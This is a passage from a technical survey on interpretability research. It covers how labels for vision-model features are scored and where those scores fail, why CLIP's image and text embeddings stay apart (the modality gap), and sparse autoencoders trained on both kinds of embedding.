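The longer prompt narrowed the list of possible meanings without adding any information about the pictures. Without it, "cat-shaped" and "cat-shaped and spotted" both fit the evidence, but only the first applies to a striped, cat-shaped animal. The score was therefore lower partly because the shorter prompt didn't specify what kind of concept the experimenters had in mind, which is close to Quine's point.

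Weaker models had different problems. InternVL3.5 38B scored 0.681 when working from its own written list of each picture's attributes and 0.959 when given correct lists, so most of its errors came from misreading the pictures. Qwen3-VL 32B improved only from 0.714 to 0.777 with correct lists but scored 1.000 when given the rule, so it could apply a rule but often failed to infer one.

The other part of the test uses photographs of 297 newly described species. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.975 when the negative examples came from the same phylum and 0.757 when they came from the same genus, where the differences are much finer.

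These results suggest that naming methods should also use near misses, which are pictures that share most properties with the top-activating examples but do not activate the feature.

### Scores that reward the wrong label

Several scores test only one of the four claims. *CoSy* uses generated pictures, as Ferrando and colleagues did to score their steering descriptions. One of its two measures, AUC, is the same kind of probability. It is the chance that a picture generated from the label activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. The other, mean activation difference, compares the average activations of the two sets. The correct labels for final-layer neurons in the classifier ResNet18 are the class names. For these neurons, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98, and random labels had 0.47. *LINE* (2026), a later paper on naming vision neurons, also describes CoSy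 as a benchmark.

AUC distinguishes a good label from a random one, but not from one that is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all cats. Generated pictures of black cats activate it as strongly as generated pictures of cats in general, and both sets are compared with the same control photographs, so "black cat" scores as well as "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 evaluation metrics for this problem. They started with the correct concept for each neuron and the list of inputs that contain it. In one check, they randomly deleted half the list to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other, they doubled the list by adding random inputs to imitate a label that is too broad. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both checks, on real neurons and on simulated ideal ones. The table gives results for real neurons.

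| Metric | Neurons whose score fell, label too narrow | Neurons whose score fell, label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top-activating inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, on a mix of top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

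The first row covers the common practice of asking people whether a label fits a neuron's top-activating images, as in the crowd ratings of Describe-and-Dissect. "Animal" fits every picture of a dog, so it gets the top score even as a label for a neuron that responds specifically to dogs.

Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and two measures that combine precision and recall (the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve). Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 pictures and its label covers those 10 and 10 others, the label matches the neuron's activity on 99.9% of pictures, but intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. This problem especially affects SAE features, which are rarely active by design.

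Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. Errors in real labels aren't random, but replacing the random additions with true broader categories gave nearly the same results.

### Changing one property of a picture

Edited pictures can separate properties that usually occur together. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as whether the breast is plain or spotted. They also used it to make 2,534 pairs by removing one kind of object from an everyday scene.

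They first matched SAE features to human annotations of ordinary photographs. For each attribute, they chose the feature that was active on the pictures that best matched the annotated ones. They then set aside the annotated pictures it covered and looked for another feature to cover the rest, up to three features. These features form a group, which counts as active if any of them is active. This allows for concepts that an SAE spreads over several features, which labels for single features miss.

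The edited pairs then test whether the group responds to the attribute itself. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each Δ is the share of pairs in which the edit switches a group on, minus the share in which it switches the group off. The first term is for the attribute that the edit adds and the second for the attribute it removes. Suppose the group for "spotted breast" switches on in 50% of pairs, the group for "plain breast" switches off in 30%, and neither ever changes the other way. The score is then 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

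A good match on ordinary photographs did not guarantee the right response to an edit. For one type of SAE trained on bird pictures, the match kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs for bird pictures, better matches tended to go with better responses, but for everyday scenes the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features. Some of the matched features for everyday scenes presumably track things that often appear with an object, so they stay active after the object is removed.

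The edits are imperfect. Klotz and colleagues rechecked a sample of the bird pairs that their automatic filter had passed and rejected about 11%. For the everyday scenes, people checked every pair in the final set.

Klotz and colleagues describe the edit test as causal, and it is in the sense that changing the picture changes the feature. The test gives evidence about whether the feature responds to the presence or absence of something in the picture, but it doesn't test what happens in the model when the feature changes.

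### Predicting activity from a description

Chiaburu and colleagues judge a description by how well a language model can use it to predict where a feature is active. They adapted the method from research on text models:

1. Divide each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every cell.
2. Show a language model the captions from five of the feature's top-activating pictures, with the feature's activation in each cell, and have it write an explanation.
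3. Give it that explanation and the captions from five other top pictures and five random ones, and have it predict the activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10.

A feature's automatic interpretability score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE type, encoder and image collection. In one setup, shuffling the captions reduced the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depended on what the captions described.

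To compare the score with human performance, a small user study had 16 people do the explaining and predicting themselves for two features, branches and water. On the 14 usable pictures, the correlation between the model's scores and theirs was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. With so few pictures and only two features, the true agreement could be weak or strong. The model's predictions were more accurate than people's for both branches (0.66 versus 0.51) and water (0.88 versus 0.63).

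Chiaburu and colleagues also computed the usual metrics for all 27 combinations and concluded that these correlate neither with the new score nor with one another. However, three metrics did correlate strongly: how many features are active at once, how similar the SAE's most similar directions are, and how far its directions lie from real embeddings. Two of the correlations were in the opposite direction from what the theory behind SAEs predicts.

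The conclusion does hold for the two metrics meant to measure interpretability most directly, the new score and the monosemanticity score, which measures how alike the pictures that activate a feature are. Neither correlated strongly with the other or with anything else. For one DINO encoder, SAE features scored higher than the raw numbers of the representation on the new score (0.35 to 0.28) but lower on monosemanticity (0.050 to 0.060), so which looks more interpretable depends on the metric. Klotz and colleagues found that monosemanticity scores barely differed between trained and untrained SAEs.

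The new score has problems too. A low value may come from an incoherent feature, a poor explanation, or captions that omit the relevant property. The score also uses a mix of top and random pictures, and when Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on such a mix, it often failed to penalise labels that were too broad.

### When random words work as well

A label can also seem right because adding it improves a model's accuracy. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this inference for CLIP in *Waffling around for Performance*. An earlier method used GPT-3 to describe each class in sentences such as "waffle, which has a round shape", then chose the class whose sentences were on average most similar to the picture. This improved accuracy, apparently because the descriptions gave CLIP useful information.

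Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m", and used the same ones for every class. They called the method WaffleCLIP. The table shows average accuracy on eight image collections with one of CLIP's smaller encoders.

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the standard sentence | 57.34% |
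| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| GPT-3's descriptions with their words scrambled | 57.55% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.03% |
| A broad category such as "food", where one applied | 58.96% |

With a larger encoder, GPT-3's descriptions were slightly ahead, at 69.14% to 68.95%. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. A class's embedding depends partly on how the sentence is worded, and averaging over 30 variants reduces this effect, as averaging over 80 templates did in the original CLIP work. Adding random noise directly to the embeddings did not help, so the variation has to come from the text. Using only the best-matching description for each class, instead of averaging, removed the gain, although it should have worked well if CLIP were using the details in the descriptions.

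The meaning of the words does have some effect on CLIP. Descriptions of the wrong class lowered accuracy below that of plain CLIP. Adding a broad category helped most where class names were vague or ambiguous. On satellite pictures with labels such as "Industrial", adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%. GPT-3's descriptions also changed more individual predictions than random text did, and adding them to random text and broad categories raised average accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%.

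An improvement in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the added words describe what the model detects, unless random words fail to produce the same improvement. But WaffleCLIP provides little evidence about labels of single features, because Roth and colleagues added words to class names and never measured a feature's activity. Their result gives no reason to think that "stripes" and "foot loud" would predict a stripe detector's activity equally well.

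### Scoring without reading the explanation

Later work applied a similar control to explanations of single features, though in language models. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a test in which a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit an explanation. In some passages, the marks show where the feature was active. In the others, the feature was inactive and software placed the marks at random.

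The software tended to mark too many words. In stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. A rule that was given the number of marks in the inactive passages, and answered "yes" to any other number, got a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without reading any text, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. A version that used only the marks, without being given that number, got 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

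The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen removed the cue, the results of the one model tested hardly changed. On passages cut at random points from ordinary text, predictions based on the real explanation had an average correlation of 0.331 with the feature's activity, compared with only 0.013 for predictions based on another feature's explanation. So wrong explanations failed here, unlike the random class descriptions. Chen shows that a high score means little until someone reports what a rule could score without the explanation, but does not show that published rankings of methods are wrong.

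The vision score may need the same check, because half of its test pictures are ones that activate the feature strongly. A model that recognized those pictures and predicted high values all over them would get some correlation without locating where the feature activates. Chen measured a similar effect in OpenAI's tests of 400 neurons in a text model. Using only each passage's average activation gives a correlation of 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions from explanations got 0.160. Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions as a control, but giving the model another feature's explanation would test the labels more directly.

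### Testing a label for its use

None of these scores tests the effect claim, and no amount of evidence about when a feature is active can settle it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves this for a broad class of models. For example, suppose a representation has two numbers, and the second is zero for every natural input. One model outputs the first number, and another outputs the first plus five times the second. The two models give the same output on every natural input, but if a researcher raises the second number by 1, the first model's output stays the same and the other's rises by 5.

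The difference is large in real language models. Guo and colleagues looked for features involved in completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four models, estimates from the model's gradients (which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the model) predicted the direction of such effects in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from how activity and output vary together.

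Guo and colleagues also offer a remedy, which is to choose features by their estimated effect instead of by correlation. Features chosen this way had larger average effects on new prompts. This supports the common argument that an imperfect label can still be useful if someone tests it for the intended task.

The imaginary pet neuron labelled "dog", for example, would make a good first filter for someone who must not miss a dog, because it was active on both dogs. It would also work for collecting dog pictures, if the collector is willing to discard one in three by hand. But anyone who wants to stop a model from recognising dogs needs evidence that weakening the neuron has that effect, and neither share in the table provides any.

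Each of these tests covers one use and one set of inputs. Moving the dog filter from family photographs to security footage or cartoons requires a new test. The boundary claim is much harder to support because it covers every such setting, including borderline cases on which people disagree.

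## Why image and text embeddings stay apart

In CLIP and similar models, image embeddings lie in one region of the shared space and text embeddings in another. This matters for methods such as CLIP-Dissect and SpLiCE, which name what a model represents by comparing images with words in that space. The size of the separation probably doesn't measure how much words fail to capture, because most of the evidence points to other causes, although incomplete captions do seem to widen it.

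### The gap between averages and the gap within a pair

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the modality gap as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. For *N* images *x* with captions *y*, it is

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

The length of *g* is the size of the gap. For CLIP, whose embeddings all have length 1, the gap was 0.82 on 5,000 captioned photographs. The team found similar gaps in models that pair text with videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

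The difference within a single image-caption pair is *xᵢ* − *yᵢ*. The modality gap is the average of these differences, so they can cancel out. Suppose two images have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their captions have embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), respectively. The image and caption averages are equal, so the gap is zero, but each image is closest to the other image's caption.

The opposite can happen too, as in this invented example with three dimensions:

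| | Image | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, −0.8) |
| Car | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, −0.8) |

The dog image has a cosine of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 with its own caption, −0.64 with the car caption and 0.64 with the car image. It is therefore closer to the car image than to its own caption, but its own caption still ranks above the car caption. In both pairs, the image and caption differ by exactly the gap, (0, 0, 1.6). The first two coordinates distinguish dogs from cars, and the third only distinguishes images from text.

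The contrastive loss depends only on the difference between the cosines, which is 0.36 here, so at a temperature of 0.01, closing the gap would barely reduce the loss. Real gaps are smaller than this one, but the geometry is realistic. Chowers and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that, in several models, the gap is nearly perpendicular to the differences among images and among texts.

### Separate cones before training

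Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the random weights an encoder starts with. An untrained encoder gives embeddings that all point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image encoder, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99.

One reason is that many networks set negative numbers to zero between layers. The vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. After this step they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Liang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a random layer with this step very probably increases the cosine between two inputs, so the outputs of a deep network fall within a narrow cone. The cone's direction depends on the random weights. When the team fed the same data to 25 untrained copies of a network, each with different random weights, they got 25 distinct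 cones. Two encoders' embeddings therefore start apart before training, even if both encoders process the same kind of input.

Training can also create a gap between image and text embeddings that start close together. Liang and colleagues trained one CLIP model from an ordinary random start, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. Before training a second model, they rotated its text embeddings onto its image embeddings, which reduced the gap to 0.04. Training then widened it to 0.75.

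They also moved a trained CLIP model's image and text embeddings closer together and found that the loss rose at CLIP's temperature of 0.01. At higher temperatures, this rise disappeared. A small simulation reproduced the rise, but only when some images were closer to a wrong caption than to their own. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains after training even without the causes proposed earlier, such as different kinds of data and separate starting cones. It therefore suggests the name "contrastive gap".

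### Captions that say less than images

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that image and text embeddings stay apart mainly because captions leave out information. A photograph of a red car on a wet street might have the caption "my new car" or "rainy evening". The image encoder can't determine which caption the photograph has, so it can't produce an embedding that matches the caption exactly. Once matched pairs are as similar as they can get, training can reduce the loss further only by making mismatched pairs less similar. Because the loss compares images only with texts, this pushes the two groups apart.

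To test the idea, they trained small CLIP models on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in five attributes, including size and colour. Each caption named the digit and one to five of the attributes. The pictures stayed the same, but the gap shrank as the captions named more attributes. When the captions named all five, training closed even a large initial gap. The team then trained CLIP models on web images with full, half or quarter captions, and again fuller captions gave smaller gaps.

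Another test replaced the text encoder with an exact copy of the image encoder and paired 2,048 photographs with themselves. The gap grew from zero to only 0.058. When the second copy of each photograph was randomly cropped half of the time, the gap reached 0.265. Missing information therefore had a larger effect than the contrastive loss alone, at least in this setup.

Chowers and colleagues object that missing information alone doesn't create a gap. If two images share one caption, the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. Schrodi and colleagues offer a counterexample with two images and two captions on a circle, where one pair in three is mismatched. They searched the possible angles in steps of six degrees, and the arrangement with the lowest loss had a gap.

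The counterexample is weaker than it looks because the loss depends only on differences between cosines. With two correct pairs for every mismatched one, the best difference at a temperature of 1 is log 2, or about 0.693. The arrangement in the counterexample has cosines of 0.105 and −0.588, a difference of 0.692. But if each image coincides with its correct caption and the two pairs are 72.1 degrees apart, the cosines are 1 and 0.307, which gives the best difference with no gap. The six-degree grid narrowly misses this solution. In this example, inconsistent captions make a gap harmless to the loss but don't require one. The training experiments are better evidence that missing information matters in practice.

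### Low temperatures

Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, explain why training closes the gap so slowly. They assume that one coordinate equals γ for every image and −γ for every text. If *cᵢⱼ* is the cosine between image *i* and text *j* without that coordinate, the full cosine is

$$s_{ij}=(1-\gamma^2)\,c_{ij}-\gamma^2$$

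In the example with the dog and the car, γ is 0.8. As before, the formula gives −0.28 for matched pairs (*c* = 1) and −0.64 for mismatched ones (*c* = 0).

The term −γ² is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the loss. The rest depends on (1 − γ²)/τ, where τ is the temperature. Training can increase this ratio by closing the gap or by lowering the temperature. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the ratio in the example is about 5. Closing the gap completely would raise it to about 14, as would lowering the temperature to 0.025 with the gap unchanged.

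Yaras and colleagues proved that the temperature falls so quickly that the gap shrinks no faster than 1/(log *t*)², where *t* is training time. At that rate, training for 1,000,000 steps instead of 1,000 would only cut the gap to a quarter. The proof assumes that every correct caption already ranks first by a fixed margin. In a run of 10,000 steps on 2,048 image–caption pairs, the gap followed the predicted curve. Very early in training, when most images are still closer to wrong captions, the gap grows. It grew during the first ten steps in all 100 random starts the team tried.

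The same formula may explain another result from Schrodi and colleagues. They continued training a full-caption model on quarter captions, which make the correct match less certain. The gap grew more when they froze the temperature than when the model could adjust it. A larger gap reduces (1 − γ²)/τ and makes the probabilities more even, so it can partly substitute for a higher temperature.

In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two image encoders, without text, to match two altered versions of each handwritten digit. The encoders started with identical weights but were updated separately. Their average embeddings ended up 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, compared with 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09.

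The paper's explanation is that a low temperature magnifies the loss from mistakes. At a temperature of 0.01, if a wrong partner beats the right one by 0.05, the loss is about 0.05/0.01 = 5. If the encoders can't correct the mistake, they can still reduce the loss to about 1 by squeezing all the similarities together until the difference is 0.01. Each image is then almost equally similar to every embedding from the other encoder, so those embeddings form a tight cluster some distance away from it. The experiment shows that the gap can form without text or different starting weights, but it doesn't rule out a role for missing information, because random crops and noise gave each version details that the other lacked.

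### Two theorems about how the gap forms

Chowers and colleagues explain why the gap ends up at right angles to everything else. They treat the embeddings as points that training moves directly, without an encoder. Let *Sᵢ* be the sum, over all images, of the probability that the image belongs with caption *i*. The average of *Sᵢ* across captions is 1. The loss pulls each caption towards its own image and pushes it away from images in general. Along the line between the image and caption groups, the net pull is approximately proportional to 1 − *Sᵢ*.

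The first theorem assumes that images and captions form two tight clusters whose distance is much larger than their width. In that case,

$$S_i\approx 1+\frac{2}{\tau}\,g\cdot(y_i-\bar y)$$

where *ȳ* is the average caption embedding. Suppose the gap has length 1 and the temperature is 0.1. A caption that is 0.01 closer to the images than average has an *S* of about 1.2, so the loss pushes it back. A caption that is 0.01 farther away has an *S* of about 0.8, so the loss pulls it in. Each cluster becomes flatter in the direction of the gap.

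The second theorem starts from clusters that are already flat in some direction, with every image at position *a* and every caption at *b*. The force on a caption in this direction is then proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-S_i)(a-b)$$

If *S* is exactly 1 for every caption, and the corresponding sum is 1 for every image, the forces cancel and the distance *a* − *b* never changes. Training can still align the pairs in all other directions, which leaves the same difference within every pair, as in the dog and car example.

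The assumption of tight, separated clusters seems reasonable for CLIP. In 50 random starts, the distances within each cluster were much smaller than the distance between clusters. The condition on *S* is more demanding because it must hold at every step after the clusters become flat. In the team's simulations, it roughly held late in training but not at the start. In one simulation that began with completely flat clusters, *S* was above 1 for captions near the centre of their cluster. Those captions moved away first, the clusters lost their flat shape, and the gap eventually closed.

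The starting arrangement matters in other simulations as well. When Schrodi and colleagues trained 1,000 randomly placed pairs directly, without encoders, the gap almost vanished. Those points did not start in tight clusters, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorems. The digit models are harder to reconcile with the theorems, because their gap started large and closed when the captions were complete. Presumably those models did not meet some condition of the theorems.

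Separate starting cones, low temperatures and imperfect matches can all contribute to the gap, and their effects are hard to tell apart. How much each contributes in the largest models is unknown, because most of these experiments used small models or little data. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes most earlier work for testing its explanations on only a few pairs.

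### What the gap does to naming

Adding the same vector to every word embedding changes each word's dot product with an image by the same amount, so the ranking of the words stays the same. The same is true of cosines if the shift is at right angles to the differences among the words. In the example, moving both captions by the gap raises their cosines with the dog image from −0.28 and −0.64 to 1 and 0.64. The right caption's cosine is higher by 0.36 both before and after the move. CLIP-Dissect can therefore find the right word despite a constant gap.

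A fixed threshold, however, can give the wrong labels even when the ranking is right. Suppose a program attaches every word whose cosine with an image exceeds 0.5. Before the shift, the dog image gets no label, and afterwards it gets both "dog" and "car". A threshold also means different things for different kinds of comparison, since the dog and car images have a cosine of 0.64 with each other even before the shift.

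The gap also interferes with methods such as SpLiCE that rebuild an image embedding from word embeddings. Both captions in the example have a third coordinate of −0.8, while the dog image has 0.8. Adding any positive amount of either caption makes the reconstruction worse, so the best non-negative weights are both zero. SpLiCE subtracts the average image from each image and the average caption from each caption, which solves the problem in this example. The dog image and its caption both become (0.3, −0.3, 0), so the caption with weight 1 rebuilds the image exactly.

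Subtracting the averages doesn't fully align real image and text embeddings. In *The Geometry of Compromise*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with CLIP embeddings and reduced the gap by 97%, from 0.686 to 0.020. The average cosine between an image and its caption was still only about 0.315, an angle of roughly 72 degrees. A list of words can therefore miss much of an individual image embedding even when the modality gap is almost gone.

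The distance that remains after subtracting the averages matters most when one kind of embedding has to replace the other. For example, a user might give image embeddings to a captioning model that was trained to turn text embeddings into sentences. In the tests by Liu, Yang and colleagues, subtracting the averages did not improve the captions by one standard measure. Across their comparisons, the remaining distance explained 98.6% of the variation in performance on such tasks, compared with 69.1% for the uncorrected distance.

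Schrodi and colleagues found another sign that image and text embeddings are arranged differently. They averaged the embeddings of each class in several image collections and ranked each class's nearest neighbours, once among images and once among texts. For most collections, the two rankings disagreed about roughly half of all pairs of neighbours, as two random rankings would, and moving one group of embeddings as a block can't fix that disagreement.

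### Closing the gap after training

The simplest way to close the gap is to move the embeddings of a trained model. Chowers and colleagues first remove the part of the shift that would change the differences among the word embeddings, then move the word embeddings towards the image embeddings. Accuracy stays the same by design, but the labels become more stable when random noise disturbs the word embeddings.

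In their analysis, noise has more effect on the choice between two words when the image is farther from the midpoint between them. In the example, the shift reduces the dog image's distance from the midpoint of the two captions from 1.66 to 0.42. The image still favours the correct caption by 0.36, but the noise in the comparison is only about a quarter as large.

The team found this improvement in several CLIP-like models, both with random noise and after rounding the embeddings to save storage. Answers to questions about images also became more accurate when the team reworded the options, although rewording doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. This helps with naming, because a label shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent phrases someone used.

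Other ways of moving embeddings do change accuracy, because real gaps aren't exactly at right angles to the rest of the space and rescaling the embeddings afterwards alters the angles. In tests by Liang and colleagues, accuracy was highest with a smaller gap on satellite pictures (56.5%, up from 54.1%) and with a larger gap on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs (90.8%, up from 90.1%). Enlarging CLIP's gap from 0.82 to 0.97 also made CLIP slightly less likely to give photographs of people crime-related or animal labels. When Schrodi and colleagues deleted the few coordinates that contribute most to the gap, the gap closed, but retrieval and classification became worse. Deleting more coordinates only partly reversed the decline.

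In medical data, partly closing the gap between image and text embeddings often works best. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, moved the two sets of embeddings towards each other by varying amounts, then trained a simple classifier on both together. Moderate shifts consistently improved performance. Closing the gap completely sometimes gave slightly worse results than the best partial shift, especially for medical models on retinal photographs, but the team still considers it better than leaving the gap unchanged.

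Restrepo and colleagues suggest that fully closing the gap removes information specific to images or text. A constant shift alone can't do that, because the classifier can compensate by changing its offset. The decline more likely comes from rescaling the embeddings to length 1 after the shift, or from the way the classifier learns. The results come from a classifier that takes images and text together as input, so they don't directly show what size of gap is best for choosing words.

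### Training with a smaller gap

Developers can also narrow the gap by changing the training. Yaras and colleagues kept the temperature high or swapped some image and text embeddings during training. Models with smaller gaps were clearly better at retrieving images and captions, but gap size had little relation to classification accuracy. On a difficult test of visual details, a model with a gap of 0.294 scored 14.3%, one with 0.122 scored 11.9%, and one with 0.019 scored 14.8%.

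Some methods make classification less accurate. Mager and colleagues trained CLIP further on captioned photographs in several ways, then tested how well it could classify ImageNet pictures without any more training. The last column shows how often the model ranked the right caption first for a photograph.

| Training method | Gap | ImageNet accuracy | Right caption first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, low temperature | 0.88 | 51.9% | 75.8% |
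| High temperature | 0.02 | 15.5% | 49.7% |
| Extra terms in the loss that discourage a gap | 0.12 | 43.6% | 76.3% |
| Mixed embeddings, ratio 0.01 | 0.12 | 54.0% | 75.8% |
| Mixed embeddings, ratio 0.50 | 0.05 | 46.3% | 75.2% |

The mixing method swaps some images with their captions within a batch. Training then pushes an image away from some other images as well as from the wrong captions, so separating images from captions is no longer enough to keep the loss low. A little mixing improved classification, but a lot made it worse.

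The third and fourth rows have the same gap, but their ImageNet accuracy differs by more than ten points. The size of the gap therefore can't explain the loss of accuracy, which must depend on what else the training changed. High temperature nearly ruined CLIP's ability to name ImageNet pictures, but it made the objects in the captioned photographs much easier for a simple trained classifier to detect. The embeddings contained the information, but comparing them with class names no longer retrieved it well.

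Liu, Yang and colleagues report a similar trade-off for their own training method, which is designed to match the shapes of the two groups as well as their averages. A mild version reduced the distance between images and captions by 66.6% but lowered accuracy by 4.84%. A stronger version reduced the distance by 82.3% and improved a standard captioning score by 57.1%.

Comparisons of existing models don't reveal an ideal gap size either. Among 98 models that Schrodi and colleagues examined, those with larger gaps performed slightly better, probably because they also tended to be larger or trained on more data. When the team compared only models trained on the same data, smaller gaps went with better performance in seven of ten comparisons, but few of these correlations were statistically significant.

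### How much the gap reveals about what words leave out

The gap can be large even when words leave nothing out. In the dog and car example, it is 1.6 even though the captions preserve everything that distinguishes the two images. In the experiment by Mager and colleagues, changing only the temperature raised the gap between two image encoders from 0.07 to 0.75, with no words involved.

The gap can also be small when words leave out a lot. Suppose two photographs show the same dog, facing left in one and right in the other. Their embeddings are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and both have the caption "a dog", with the embedding (1, 0). The average image embedding is (0.8, 0), so the gap is only 0.2, but the text embedding doesn't encode which way the dog faces. The second coordinate is an extreme case of a single-modality concept, a feature that is active almost only for images, only for sounds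 or only for text.

The gap is more informative when two models' training differs only in the captions. A larger gap then suggests that the captions include less of what the images show, as in the experiments with shortened captions, but it doesn't identify which details are missing. The distance that remains between paired images and captions after subtracting the averages is a closer measure of what words lose, but it also includes differences in wording and errors by both encoders. Finding the particular directions in which images vary and texts do not still requires a separate search.

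## Which concepts images and words have in common

One way to search for those directions is to train a single sparse autoencoder on both image and text embeddings, then check which inputs activate each feature. If one feature is active for both photographs of surfboards and captions about them, images and text have that concept in common. But they may also have a concept in common when a feature is active only for photographs, because a second feature may represent the same concept for captions.

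Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish when a feature is active from what information it carries (*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, 2026). The table gives an example of each combination; the last example is invented.

| | Information common to images and text | Information specific to one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Active for images only | Surfboards in photographs, with other features for surfboards in captions | Bad cropping |
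| Active for both | Red objects and the word "red" | Blurred photographs and captions in capital letters |

A count of the features that are active only for images includes features for both surfboards and bad cropping, so it can't measure how much of an image has no counterpart in text.

### Most features are active for one kind of input

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings from four models: CLIP, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP 2, and AIMv2. The 600,000 embeddings came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. For each feature *i*, they computed a modality score,

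$$\text{modality score}_i=\frac{\bar z_i^{\text{image}}}{\bar z_i^{\text{image}}+\bar z_i^{\text{text}}}$$

where the bars stand for the feature's average activation over images and over texts. A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, 0 means that only texts do, and 0.5 means that both do equally. In all four models, the scores piled up at 0 and 1. Some features had scores near 0.5, but they contributed very little of the total activation.

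Rare features can't explain this result, since the 512 most active of the 4,096 features carry nearly all the activation and also recur from one training run to the next. The measure of agreement between two runs, with directions *d* and *d′*, uses the one-to-one matching π that gives the highest average similarity over all *m* features:

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

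This measure was 0.16 for all features and 0.92 for the 512 most active. The team also varied the training data from five images per text to five texts per image. Changing the mixture affected how many image features and text features the SAE found, but the most active features stayed much the same.

Rare features are often meaningful too. The team found some for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, but another training run may not produce them. If one SAE has no feature for yaks in captions, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't connect pictures of yaks with the word.

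Many features that are active only for images or only for text do not themselves encode the difference between the two. The team tested this by using each feature's direction to classify embeddings as images or text. A direction that fully separates the two would always be right, while one at right angles to the difference would be right half the time, which is chance. The most active features often separated images from text well, but many others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance.

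This happens because an SAE keeps only the highest activations and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a "dog" feature gets a value of 0.50 from photographs of dogs and 0.45 from captions about dogs, and the cutoff is 0.48. Only the photographs activate the feature, so its modality score is 1 even though the two values were almost the same.

To find features that work together across images and text, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score for each pair of features:

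$$B_{ij}=\overline{z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}}\;(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The bridge score of an image feature and a text feature is the average product of their activations over matching images and captions, multiplied by the cosine between their directions. Suppose an image feature for surfboards has an activation of 0.8 and a text feature for surfing has an activation of 0.5 on the same tenth of the pairs, and both are 0 on the rest. The average product is 0.04, so if their directions have a cosine of 0.5, the bridge score is 0.02. A text feature for bananas that is never active on those captions has a bridge score of 0 with the surfboard feature.

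One image feature often had high scores with several text features. The image feature for surfboards, for example, had links to a cluster of descriptions. A visual concept may therefore correspond to a group of text features, which a search for a single match could miss. The score also favours features that are active often. A feature active on every image and another active on every text would have a high average product whatever they represented, and only the angle between their directions could lower the score.

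### An SAE that favours equal energy

Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that a concept common to images and text should leave an equally strong trace in both. They define a feature's energy as its average squared activation and call this idea the Iso-Energy Assumption. For a shared feature *k*, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_k^{\text{image}})^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(z_k^{\text{text}})^2\big]$$

Their SAE encourages this indirectly. Its loss has an extra term that favors activating the same features to similar degrees for an image and its caption, measured by the cosine between the two sets of activations. If the activations match, the energies match too.

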